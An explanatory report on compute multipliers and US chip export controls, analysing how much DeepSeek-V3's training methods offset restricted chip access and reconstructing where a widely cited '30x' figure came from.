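# Compute multipliers and catching up under restricted access to training compute

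## What is a compute multiplier, and what do chip restrictions take away?

A compute multiplier is the factor by which a better training method cuts the computation an AI model needs to reach a given level of performance. A method with a 2x multiplier needs half the computation. The idea became politically important in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model about as good at reasoning as OpenAI's o1, while US export controls barred sales of the best AI chips to China. If better methods can stand in for chips, the controls achieve less than the officials who wrote them hoped. People disagree about how large the multiplier would have to be to make up for the missing chips. A commenter on the forum LessWrong put it at 30x after R1's release.

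### Training compute and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Language models learn from text cut into tokens (pieces about the size of a short word), and a rule of thumb gives the compute from two numbers:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

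Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per active parameter for each training token. When the model predicts a token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, and only those count as active. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

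Scaling laws describe how a model's results improve with training compute. In the usual form, the avoidable part of a model's error falls as a power of compute, so ten times the compute cuts it by about the same proportion however much compute a lab starts with. Dario Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* gives an example in dollars. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. The figures are illustrative, and Amodei is an interested party who runs Anthropic, a leading US lab, and wrote the essay to defend the controls. But they follow the standard pattern, in which multiplying compute by the same factor improves performance by roughly the same amount. This is why comparisons between labs usually use ratios ("10x less") rather than differences.

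A lab with a fixed amount of compute must choose between training a bigger model and training on more text. Training is compute-optimal when the split gives the best result for that amount of compute. The ratio most people quote, from DeepMind's 2022 work on its Chinchilla model, is about 20 tokens per parameter, though it varies with the data and the model's design. For 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that ratio gives about 224 billion parameters and 4.5 trillion tokens. The 100-billion-parameter model above, with 100 tokens per parameter, is less than half that size, for reasons a developer would have that are explained below.

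### Multipliers and effective compute

A scaling law describes the curve for one training method, and a better method shifts the curve. In Amodei's example, a 2x multiplier lets the lab score 40% on coding tasks for $5 million instead of $10 million, and 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. He writes that every frontier company regularly finds such multipliers, often small ones (about 1.2x), sometimes medium ones (about 2x), and occasionally very large ones (about 10x).

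Multipliers from separate improvements multiply together, at least when the improvements don't overlap, so four gains of 1.2x make about 2.1x. A lab would need about nineteen gains of 1.2x to reach 30x, or five of 2x, or one of 10x and one of 3x. The richest labs don't buy fewer chips because of these gains. Amodei observes that companies put the whole saving into a smarter model for the same money, because the smarter model is worth so much more to them.

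Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, defines effective compute in its Gradient Updates newsletter as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over an older method. Suppose a compute-rich lab trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and standard methods. A compute-poor lab has a tenth as much compute, 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but its method is 3x as efficient as the standard ones. Its effective compute is 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it is still about 3.3x behind.

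A 3x compute multiplier closes nearly half of the performance gap created by a tenfold difference in compute, because each equal ratio of compute adds the same amount of performance (the base-10 logarithm of 3 is 0.48). With Amodei's illustrative numbers, the compute-poor lab would trail by about 10 percentage points instead of 20. The gain lasts only until the compute-rich lab also uses the method, when the ratio returns to 10x.

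It may even be worse than 10x, because a multiplier can change with scale. Epoch AI's example comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3x more efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26x more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending that trend to 10²³ FLOP would give more than 20,000x, but the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP or below, so that number is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude and deserves little trust. Still, the multiplier grew with compute, and if other methods behave like this, a lab with more compute gets more out of the same idea.

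### Gains that pass for multipliers

Some improvements look like compute multipliers but aren't, or are only under a looser definition. The most common confusion is over small models, which can take more compute to train than the larger models they match. Suppose a new model with 50 billion parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens, matches the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example. It looks twice as efficient because it is half the size, but the rule of thumb gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its training, twice the compute of the older model. The developer has used more training compute to get a model that costs half as much to run. That makes sense for a company with many users, and it explains why so many models are smaller than the compute-optimal size, but it doesn't help a lab that is short of training compute.

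Hardware is harder to classify, because Amodei writes that new generations of chips have "the same effect" as better algorithms. He is right if training is measured in dollars, but a faster chip doesn't change how many FLOP a method needs; it performs the same 6 × 10²⁴ operations in less time. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the computing speed of Nvidia's top data-centre chips at 16-bit precision doubled every 1.43 years, while release prices took about five years to double. An analysis of export controls has to separate these hardware gains from algorithmic ones, because newer hardware is exactly what the controls withhold.

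The skill of keeping chips busy falls between the two. Training runs use only part of a chip's theoretical speed, and engineers who raise that share from 30% to 45% get 1.5x more training out of the same machines. Amodei counts this as a multiplier too, and he says the innovations in DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, were mostly this kind of engineering. Higher utilization helps a lab with a fixed stock of chips, but the gain is limited. A lab already at 40% of peak speed can gain at most 2.5x, and in practice much less.

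Better data can also act as a compute multiplier, especially in post-training, the stage after training on bulk text when developers train the model on worked examples, human ratings and problems with checkable answers. Good post-training data can raise a coding score a lot for little compute. Epoch AI's definition includes such gains, and the newsletter's author thinks that better data, across all stages of training, may account for most of what people have been calling algorithmic progress. There is a fair case for that definition, since the lab does reach the result with less training compute. But the size of the multiplier then depends heavily on the test. Data aimed at programming problems may be worth 10x on a programming benchmark and close to nothing on translation. The FLOP count also omits much of what goes into making the data, such as annotators' work or the compute that another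 model used to write synthetic examples. A rival can copy an architecture from a paper, but the best datasets mostly stay private, so data and architecture multipliers of the same size can have quite different effects on who catches up with whom.

### What the export controls restrict

The effective compute of a training run is a product:

effective compute = multiplier × number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × running time

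Export controls limit the number and speed of the chips a lab can use. They don't directly limit the multiplier, since labs in any country can use published methods. A lab can also train for longer, until the delay would make the model out of date by the time it is finished. Chris McGuire, who argues for keeping the controls in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, claims that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, electricity and algorithmic innovation, and that the American advantage rests on computing power alone. If he is right about algorithms, Chinese labs have no lasting advantage or handicap in their multipliers, and the gap in chips leaves them with the same proportional gap in effective compute.

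Chip controls are based on performance thresholds. According to McGuire, the first threshold, set in October 2022, was the performance of the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the H800, a version of its newer H100 with slower connections between chips, until the US government barred that too in October 2023. Its successor for the Chinese market was the H20, which Amodei describes as less efficient for training and more efficient for running finished models. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the best controlled chip is 23.6 times as fast as the best uncontrolled one. With the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip that the government opened to licensed sale in January 2026, the ratio would fall to 3.54. The two figures differ by a factor of 6.7, which fits McGuire's statement that the H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20. Both figures compare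 single chips, so a buyer can make up the difference by using more of the slower chips, provided enough are for sale.

Controls on chipmaking tools are meant to stop China from making the restricted chips itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, set the rules in 2022 and summarised them in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Suppliers need a licence to equip Chinese factories that make logic chips of advanced design at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, and there are matching limits for memory chips. US citizens and companies also need a licence to help such factories. Chinese designers can't have the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC make advanced AI chips for them either. According to McGuire, the effect is that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is stuck at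 the 7-nanometre generation, which Nvidia last used for the A100.

The main rules, in order:

- 7 October 2022: BIS announces licence requirements for advanced AI chips, supercomputer uses and chipmaking tools bound for China.
- 17 October 2023: BIS releases a revision, listed in BIS's *Public Information on Export Controls Imposed on Advanced Computing*, that closes loopholes and catches the H800. The chip rules take effect on 17 November, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.
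- December 2024: The United States adds high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries. In May 2025 the Trump administration announces that it won't enforce it.
- 8 December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, as JD Supra reports.
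- 15 January 2026: BIS puts the H200 decision into a rule.
- 19 November 2026: BIS brings in a rule on remote access to chips and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of the H200 to China. The exporter has to show that American customers won't wait longer for their chips, that shipments to China stay within 50% of those to US customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the goods. The Chinese government then became an obstacle too. Deliveries were still negligible in July, according to Li (2026) in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. The first chips for ByteDance and Tencent arrived in August under Chinese import licences, and most of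 each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping H200s and any other chips of that generation to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter, and she gave no reason for stopping, according to *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* in The Straits Times. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. If the sales figure included all of them, it would come to $4,000 a chip, which seems too low, so either most of that stock isn't in the quarter's revenue or the count is wrong. For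 now the H200 can still legally be licensed, but Washington never approved the newer Blackwell chips.

### Rented compute

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could often rent chips they couldn't buy. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand grew through this business. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes the four countries as regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips.

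The rule of 19 November 2026 narrows that route. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another arms-embargoed country. Operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters also need licences to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is US-owned. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems is exempt.

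It is unclear how firmly this will hold. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS maintains that some of the renting was illegal all along because its rules already covered chips "for an entity" based in China. BIS reads that phrase to include a Chinese customer who remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster call such assertions contestable, and WilmerHale point out that BIS itself had lobbied for a new statute on remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one.

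The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At 40% of peak speed, 750 such chips would take roughly 230 days to complete the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP run from the earlier example, and more than six years to complete the compute-rich lab's run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A lab could still use them for experiments and small models. It could perhaps rent just under the limit at several sites, but BIS adds together data centres that operate as a single pool, and sites sharing one training run would look very much like a single pool.

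## What multiplier did DeepSeek-V3 show?

People often cite DeepSeek-V3 to argue that better methods can substitute for chips. DeepSeek released it in December 2024, a month before R1, with a detailed account of its training. The size of the multiplier depends on what V3 is compared with. Training V3 took less than a tenth of the compute used for Meta's largest Llama model. The gain was probably closer to 3x or 4x over the methods that leading US labs were using about a year earlier.

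### The model and its cost

V3 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The rule of thumb gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Other estimates are higher. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, gives about 250 billion FLOP per token, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, compared with 222 billion per token from the rule of thumb. The paper's figure probably includes the work of comparing tokens with one another, which the rule leaves out. The LessWrong commenter behind the 30x figure used about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and didn't show the calculation. These estimates differ by at most a factor of 1.5, which is small compared with most of the ratios below.

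DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips for just under two months. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU hours, training the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the total of 2.788 million hours comes to $5.576 million.

This figure covers the cost of one successful run. DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips. The figure for post-training is especially incomplete, because an internal model from the R1 series wrote many of the worked examples that taught V3 to reason, and 5,000 hours can hardly include training that model. Amodei points out that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of training tokens.

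The consulting firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent $1.63 billion on servers, nearly 300 times the cost of the V3 run. Both figures can be right, since the larger is the price of the company's machines and the smaller is the rent on a small part of them for two months. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites the SemiAnalysis estimate but doesn't accuse DeepSeek of deception, because DeepSeek's technical report was clear about what the smaller figure covered.

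A run of this size no longer looks unusual. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100 hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and about 6 million H200 hours for Apertus-70B. Apertus is a dense model, meaning that every parameter is active for every token, and it has roughly twice V3's active parameters. Its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly the same amount as for V3. Training took roughly twice the GPU hours, as the rule of thumb predicts, which makes DeepSeek's figure easier to believe.

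### How the techniques save compute or memory

Most of the saving in operations comes from mixture of experts. In an ordinary Transformer, each layer has an attention block, where a token draws on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately and holds most of the parameters. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced the feed-forward block with 257 small networks called experts. One of them processes every token. A router scores how well the token matches each of the other 256 and sends it to the eight with the highest scores. The layer then adds up those eight outputs, weighted by score. Each token therefore uses only nine of the 257 experts, while the model can store what it learns in all of them.

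The design is called "fine-grained" because it has many small experts. Eight experts can be chosen from 256 in about 400 trillion ways, so each can specialise more narrowly than in a layer with a few large experts. Zhao and colleagues put V3 at 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 394 billion for a dense 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family and 2,448 billion for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model.

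Routers tend to send too much work to a few experts, which leaves the chips that hold the other experts idle. The usual remedy adds a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a small adjustment to its routing score that affects only the router's choice of experts. After every training step, the software lowers the adjustment for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. In a test on a 229-billion-parameter model, replacing the penalty with this method raised the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 40.2 to 46.3, but lowered the score on MMLU, a broad exam, from 68.3 to 67.2.

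Multi-head latent attention saves memory, mostly when the finished model is running. To write its next token, a model needs two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token, and it keeps them in memory so that it doesn't have to compute them again. V3 has 128 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism), each with a key and a value of 128 numbers, which would make 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek trained the model to compress them into a single vector of 512 numbers, plus 64 that record the token's position. The memory needed is then:

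(512 + 64) numbers × 2 bytes × 61 layers ≈ 70 kilobytes per token

Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 kilobytes per token, even though it uses an older method of sharing keys and values among heads. For a text of 128,000 tokens, V3 needs about 9 gigabytes and Llama about 66. V3's technique lets a lab serve more users per chip and makes long chains of reasoning cheaper to produce. It does little to reduce pre-training FLOP, so it adds little to the compute multiplier as defined here.

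Training with 8-bit numbers also leaves the number of operations unchanged, but it makes the hardware faster, because the chip can in theory multiply 8-bit numbers at twice the speed of the 16-bit numbers that most labs were using. They also take half the space. Eight bits cover a narrow range, so software has to rescale the numbers to fit, and accuracy suffers when one very large value pushes all the others towards zero. DeepSeek's engineers rescaled in small groups, 128 numbers at a time for the signals passing through the model and blocks of 128 by 128 for its parameters, so that an outlier affects only its own group. They also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up long sums, with errors of almost 2% in one test, so they moved the running total into full-precision registers after every 128 terms. They kept the most sensitive parts, including attention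 and the router, at higher precision throughout.

DeepSeek checked the method by training two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each, and the error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. The extra speed doesn't raise a chip's total processing performance, the measure used in the export rules, because doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long gives the same total.

Multi-token prediction is meant to teach a model a little more from each passage of text. A language model normally learns by predicting the next token. During training, V3 had one additional layer that also predicted the token after that. This slightly increases the operations per token, so it saves compute only if the model then needs fewer tokens to reach the same level. In DeepSeek's test on a 229-billion-parameter model, the score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, rose from 44.5 to 53.7 and the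 score on a set of school maths problems rose from 72.3 to 74.0, but MMLU fell by about a point and the model's error on general text hardly changed. The technique therefore looks like a decent multiplier for programming but not for general text. After training, developers can drop the extra layer or keep it to draft tokens in advance, which speeds up text generation.

Much of the remaining engineering dealt with communication. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens constantly travelled between servers. Communication would have taken about as long as computation, and the H800's slow connections made this worse. The engineers restricted each token to experts in at most four servers. They also wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that processes one batch of text while another is in transit, and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data. These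 measures keep the chips busy without changing the FLOP count.

### Three comparisons

The most striking ratio comes from comparing V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released five months earlier, in July 2024. Josephson (2025) points out in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that Llama's final training run took 30.84 million H100 hours, against 2.788 million H800 hours for V3, a factor of 11. The ratio in FLOP is nearly the same. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 11.5 times the rule-of-thumb figure for V3.

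Dividing training FLOP by chip-hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip for both companies. That is a little surprising, because Meta trained at 16-bit precision and DeepSeek mostly at 8-bit, which should have made DeepSeek's chips up to twice as fast. Slower connections between the H800s and the traffic between experts seem to have cancelled that gain. If so, the hardware engineering made DeepSeek's H800s about as fast as Meta's H100s, and the factor of 11 comes almost entirely from running fewer active parameters.

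In DeepSeek's own tests of the two models before post-training, V3 did better on most benchmarks. It scored 61.6 to Llama's 49.0 on competition maths and 64.4 to 52.8 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Llama was slightly better at predicting text from the Pile, a large general collection, and that test is closer to what scaling laws measure. DeepSeek had raised the share of maths and programming in its training data, so some of V3's lead on the benchmarks probably comes from the data.

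The 11x is in large part a comparison with a deliberately simple design. Meta knew about mixture of experts but chose a dense model for Llama because it wanted training to be stable. Correcting for the ratio of training tokens to parameters would raise the multiplier. Llama's size was roughly compute-optimal by Meta's estimate, at about 39 tokens per parameter, while V3 had 400 tokens per active parameter. The LessWrong commenter estimated that a compute-optimal model with V3's architecture would need only about 60% of the compute, which would widen the gap with Llama to about 19x. This correction is uncertain because the best ratio for a mixture-of-experts model may differ from the best ratio for a dense one.

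Amodei compares V3 with the best US models instead of the best open one, using training costs in dollars. His company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote, for "a few $10M's". He guesses that the cost of a given level of performance falls about 4x a year, so a model as good as Sonnet or OpenAI's GPT-4o should by then have cost three to four times less. V3 was worse than those models, by his estimate about 2x on the scaling curve. Multiplying the two factors implies that, at the usual rate of progress, a model as good as V3 would cost about 8x less than Sonnet. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, near the upper end of what "a few" tens of millions usually means, so Amodei concludes that V3 was on trend at best.

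The 8x in this argument includes a factor of 2 for V3 being a weaker model, so the compute multiplier at equal performance is about 4x, or 2.7x if Sonnet cost $30 million. The argument is weaker because Anthropic hasn't published Sonnet's cost, and both the yearly trend and the quality gap are Amodei's own judgements. His conclusion doesn't depend much on the trend, though. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, uses a slower rate, with the compute needed for the same performance halving every eight months, or falling 2.8x a year. With the same allowance for quality, that rate predicts a model 5.7x cheaper. V3 would then be exactly on trend if Sonnet cost about $32 million, which also fits "a few $10M's".

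The third comparison comes from a LessWrong comment responding to the claim that GPT-4 cost $100 million and V3 $5.5 million, nearly 20 times less, for about the same ability. The commenter attributed most of the difference to hardware and precision. OpenAI trained the original GPT-4 in 2022 on A100s, with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By 2024 it could have done the same on 8,000 H100s, or on 4,000 with 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s were worth about 1,500 H100s by the commenter's estimate, so with the same hardware and precision the cost differed by about 3x.

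That estimate doesn't quite fit its own inputs. On the same chips, at the same precision and utilization, cost should be proportional to FLOP, and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is four times the commenter's figure for V3 and almost seven times the figure for a compute-optimal version. V3 was also the better model. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, a January 2024 version of GPT-4 scored 41% in Meta's comparison, and V3 scored 59% in DeepSeek's. So the multiplier over GPT-4 at equal performance must be well above 3x.

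The commenter thought GPT-4o was a fairer comparison. Clusters of 30,000 H100s existed when OpenAI trained it, so 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is a plausible guess for its training compute. Adjusting for a model smaller than the compute-optimal size reduces that to 4 × 10²⁵, about 15 times V3's compute with the same adjustment. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 beat GPT-4o on most benchmarks but scored lower on factual knowledge, so if the guess is right, the multiplier would be very large for models released seven months apart. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed the figure, and the guess fits badly with Amodei's account. At the speed Meta got from its H100s, 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 65 million GPU-hours and cost $130 million at $2 an hour, so either OpenAI spent several times as much on GPT-4o as Anthropic spent on Sonnet, or the guess is too high.

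| V3 compared with | Ratio | Unit | What moves the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11x | GPU hours | Llama is dense by choice |
| US models about a year older | 8x on trend, about 4x at equal performance | Dollars | Trend and quality gap are Amodei's estimates |
| Original GPT-4 | about 3x | Cost on the same chips and precision | Ignores that V3 is better |
| GPT-4o | about 15x | FLOP, both models adjusted to compute-optimal | Compute inferred from cluster size |

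The second row matters most for the question of restricted chips because it compares V3 with the labs that the controls are supposed to keep ahead. A multiplier of 3x or 4x over their methods of a year earlier is a good result for a small company, but those labs had also had a year to improve, so it isn't a lead of that size. DeepSeek may also not be responsible for all of the gain. According to CSIS, OpenAI told the *New York Times* that DeepSeek might have trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If it did, V3 benefited from compute that no estimate of its cost includes.

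### The dispute over export controls

Within weeks of V3's release, commentators were citing it as proof that the export controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may even have sped up China's AI progress. It reasons that engineers who can always get more chips have little reason to use them well, while DeepSeek's engineers couldn't "brute-force" their way to a good model and so looked for efficient methods. It adds that other Chinese companies under the same restrictions were surely doing the same, and that once China can make its own advanced chips, it will have both the chips and the methods. The article sums this up as "scarcity fosters innovation" and recommends that the United States concentrate on outpacing its competitors.

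This argument has some merit. The four-server limit and the processing units set aside for moving data make most sense on a chip with slow connections, and the analyst Ben Thompson took such choices as strong evidence that DeepSeek had trained on H800s. But these techniques brought H800s level with H100s, and a lab with better chips has less use for them. Mixture of experts and latent attention, which would help any lab, were already in DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024. High-Flyer had also been working on efficient computing before the controls existed, as CSIS points out, because a trading firm makes money by being fast.

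RAND reply that every leading lab looks for efficiency because it wants the best model its chips can train. Scarcity may push engineers towards methods that use less compute, but it also limits how many experiments they can run. If having less compute led to better ideas, small start-ups would be leading the field. Josephson adds that V3's most valuable techniques work best at large scale, so a lab needs a lot of compute to find out that they work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, didn't seem to think the controls had helped him. He said in July 2024 that money had never been the problem, but bans on advanced chips were.

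The controls had also barely begun to limit access to chips. The October 2022 rules restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and connection speed. According to CSIS, officials expected Nvidia to need years to design a chip that stayed under one limit. But Nvidia builds its chips with electrical fuses so that it can switch off defective parts, and it blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their connections. The H800 needed only minor redesign. Officials realised the mistake within weeks or months but didn't correct it until October 2023, and Chinese companies spent the intervening year buying these chips.

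DeepSeek had a large supply of chips. High-Flyer had acquired more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before any export controls. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, reported that DeepSeek also had 50,000 Hopper-generation chips, including at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. The H800s and H20s were legal when Nvidia sold them. H100s were never legal to sell to China, so any that DeepSeek had must have been smuggled, though Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the controls. Amodei guesses that 50,000 such chips would put DeepSeek within a factor of two or three of the major US labs. If the report is accurate, V3 came from a company with moderately fewer chips than its rivals, so it doesn't show what a lab could do with a thirtieth as many.

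Chip controls also probably couldn't have stopped a run as small as V3. RAND argues that tighter rules would have forced DeepSeek to use H20s. An H100 has 6.7 times the computing power of an H20, so about 13,700 H20s could have trained V3 in the same two months, and SemiAnalysis puts DeepSeek's stock at more than twice that number. Even 750 H100s, roughly what a Chinese company can rent abroad under the rule of November 2026, could train it in about five months. Amodei, who defends the controls, believes they are meant to stop Chinese labs from getting the millions of chips he expected the most powerful models of 2026 and 2027 to need, not to keep a few tens of thousands out of China. He argues that smugglers who can hide $1 billion of trade will find it hard to hide $100 billion.

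## Where does the figure of 30x come from?

The claim that a lab needs a 30x multiplier to get round chip restrictions comes from a single LessWrong comment by Vladimir Nesov, who often writes there about training compute. He was replying to another user, Thane Ruthenis, who was reacting to DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025. Nesov probably wrote the comment soon after the release, and no later than April 2025, when an archived copy of the discussion already contained it. He gave the figure in one sentence and didn't derive it, but the numbers just before it make his reasoning fairly easy to reconstruct.

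### Ruthenis's puzzle

Before R1 came out, Ruthenis argued that language models were stuck at about the level of GPT-4. Better training methods had produced models with around 70 billion parameters that matched the GPT-4 of early 2023. The same methods should have made a model of GPT-4's size clearly better than GPT-4, but as far as Ruthenis could tell, they hadn't. So, except in reasoning models such as o1, the new methods seemed to make models cheaper without making them smarter.

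Nesov replied that nobody had yet run the experiment. Many of the small models were good because developers had trained them on far more text, which isn't a gain in compute efficiency. He guessed that pretraining algorithms had improved by only 3x since GPT-4, with V3 as a possible exception, and that raw compute had grown perhaps 5x. With a 3x multiplier, a compute-optimal model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵, would have only 9x GPT-4's effective compute. He didn't think that was enough to show a plateau.

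After R1 came out, Ruthenis asked why DeepSeek's V3 was about as good as GPT-4, rather than much worse or much better, if DeepSeek's methods gave such different returns. GPT-4 had supposedly cost $100 million to train and V3 $5.5 million. Ruthenis offered a toy model in which intelligence is A × spending for one method and B × spending for the other. With those budgets, both methods reach a score of 120 only if B is about 18 times A, which would be a very unlikely coincidence if each lab had simply spent whatever it had. Ruthenis also suggested explanations other than coincidence. DeepSeek might have trained on GPT-4's outputs, or kept adjusting its methods until it reached GPT-4's level and then stopped, or every method might hit a ceiling at that level.

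Nesov thought the coincidence was mostly an illusion. People were discussing V3 because it had reached that level, and they would have been discussing DeepSeek's previous model, V2.5, if it had been as good. The costs were also closer than they looked, about 3x apart on the same hardware by his estimate. In the toy model, performance rises in proportion to spending, but actual returns are roughly logarithmic.

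The logarithm makes a big difference. At Amodei's illustrative rate of 20 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, tripling V3's budget or cutting it to a third would have moved its score by less than 10 points, so any budget from about $1.8 million to $16.5 million would have put it somewhere near GPT-4. In Ruthenis's toy model, the same budgets give scores from 40 to 360.

Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* gives a simpler partial answer by pointing out that the field had advanced a great deal since GPT-4's release in March 2023 and that imitating is easier than going first. This better explains why V3 was cheap to train than why it reached the level it did, though a lab copying a target will tend to end up near it.

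### From three training systems to 30x

To illustrate logarithmic returns, Nesov compared training systems that cost $150 million, $5 billion and $150 billion. The most expensive costs a thousand times as much as the cheapest, but he pointed out that its advantage is only twice what the $5 billion system has over the cheapest. He then wrote: "Restrictions on access to compute can only be overcome with 30x compute multipliers". The arithmetic behind this is presumably:

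- $5 billion ÷ $150 million ≈ 33
- $150 billion ÷ $5 billion = 30
- √($150 billion ÷ $150 million) = √1,000 ≈ 32

On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of a thousandfold gap is about 32x from either end, because the square root of 1,000 is about 32. The $5 billion system is almost exactly at that midpoint. A lab that has to work one step below its rival therefore has about a thirtieth of the rival's compute, and it needs a 30x multiplier that the rival lacks to reach the same effective compute.

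Nesov didn't explain why he chose these three systems, but they fit estimates he has given elsewhere. He estimated that a system with 100,000 H100s, the kind that trained the largest models of 2024, costs $4–5 billion, and he considered a $150 billion system borderline plausible for 2028. At the same price per chip, $150 million buys 3,000 to 3,750 H100s, somewhat more than the 2,048 H800s DeepSeek used for V3. The lower step is roughly the gap between V3's cluster and the largest American ones of the time, and the upper step is the further growth American labs might achieve by 2028.

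The figure of 30 doesn't actually depend on logarithmic returns. In the simplest form of the argument:

performance = a + b × log(multiplier × training compute)

where a and b are constants. Two labs perform equally well when the products in brackets are equal. The compute-poor lab's multiplier, divided by its rival's, must therefore equal the rival's lead in compute. That holds for any curve that keeps rising, including the straight lines in Ruthenis's toy model. If the compute-poor lab has a 30x multiplier and its rival has one of 3x over the same baseline, the advantage is only 10x, and a 30x lead in chips still leaves the rival 3x ahead.

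On a logarithmic scale, a 3x multiplier covers about a third of a 30x step, since log 3 ÷ log 30 is 0.32. Flat returns make a shortage of chips less damaging than the raw ratio suggests, but they also mean that an efficient method helps less. That seems to be why Nesov went straight from explaining away the coincidence to dismissing V3 as a way round the restrictions.

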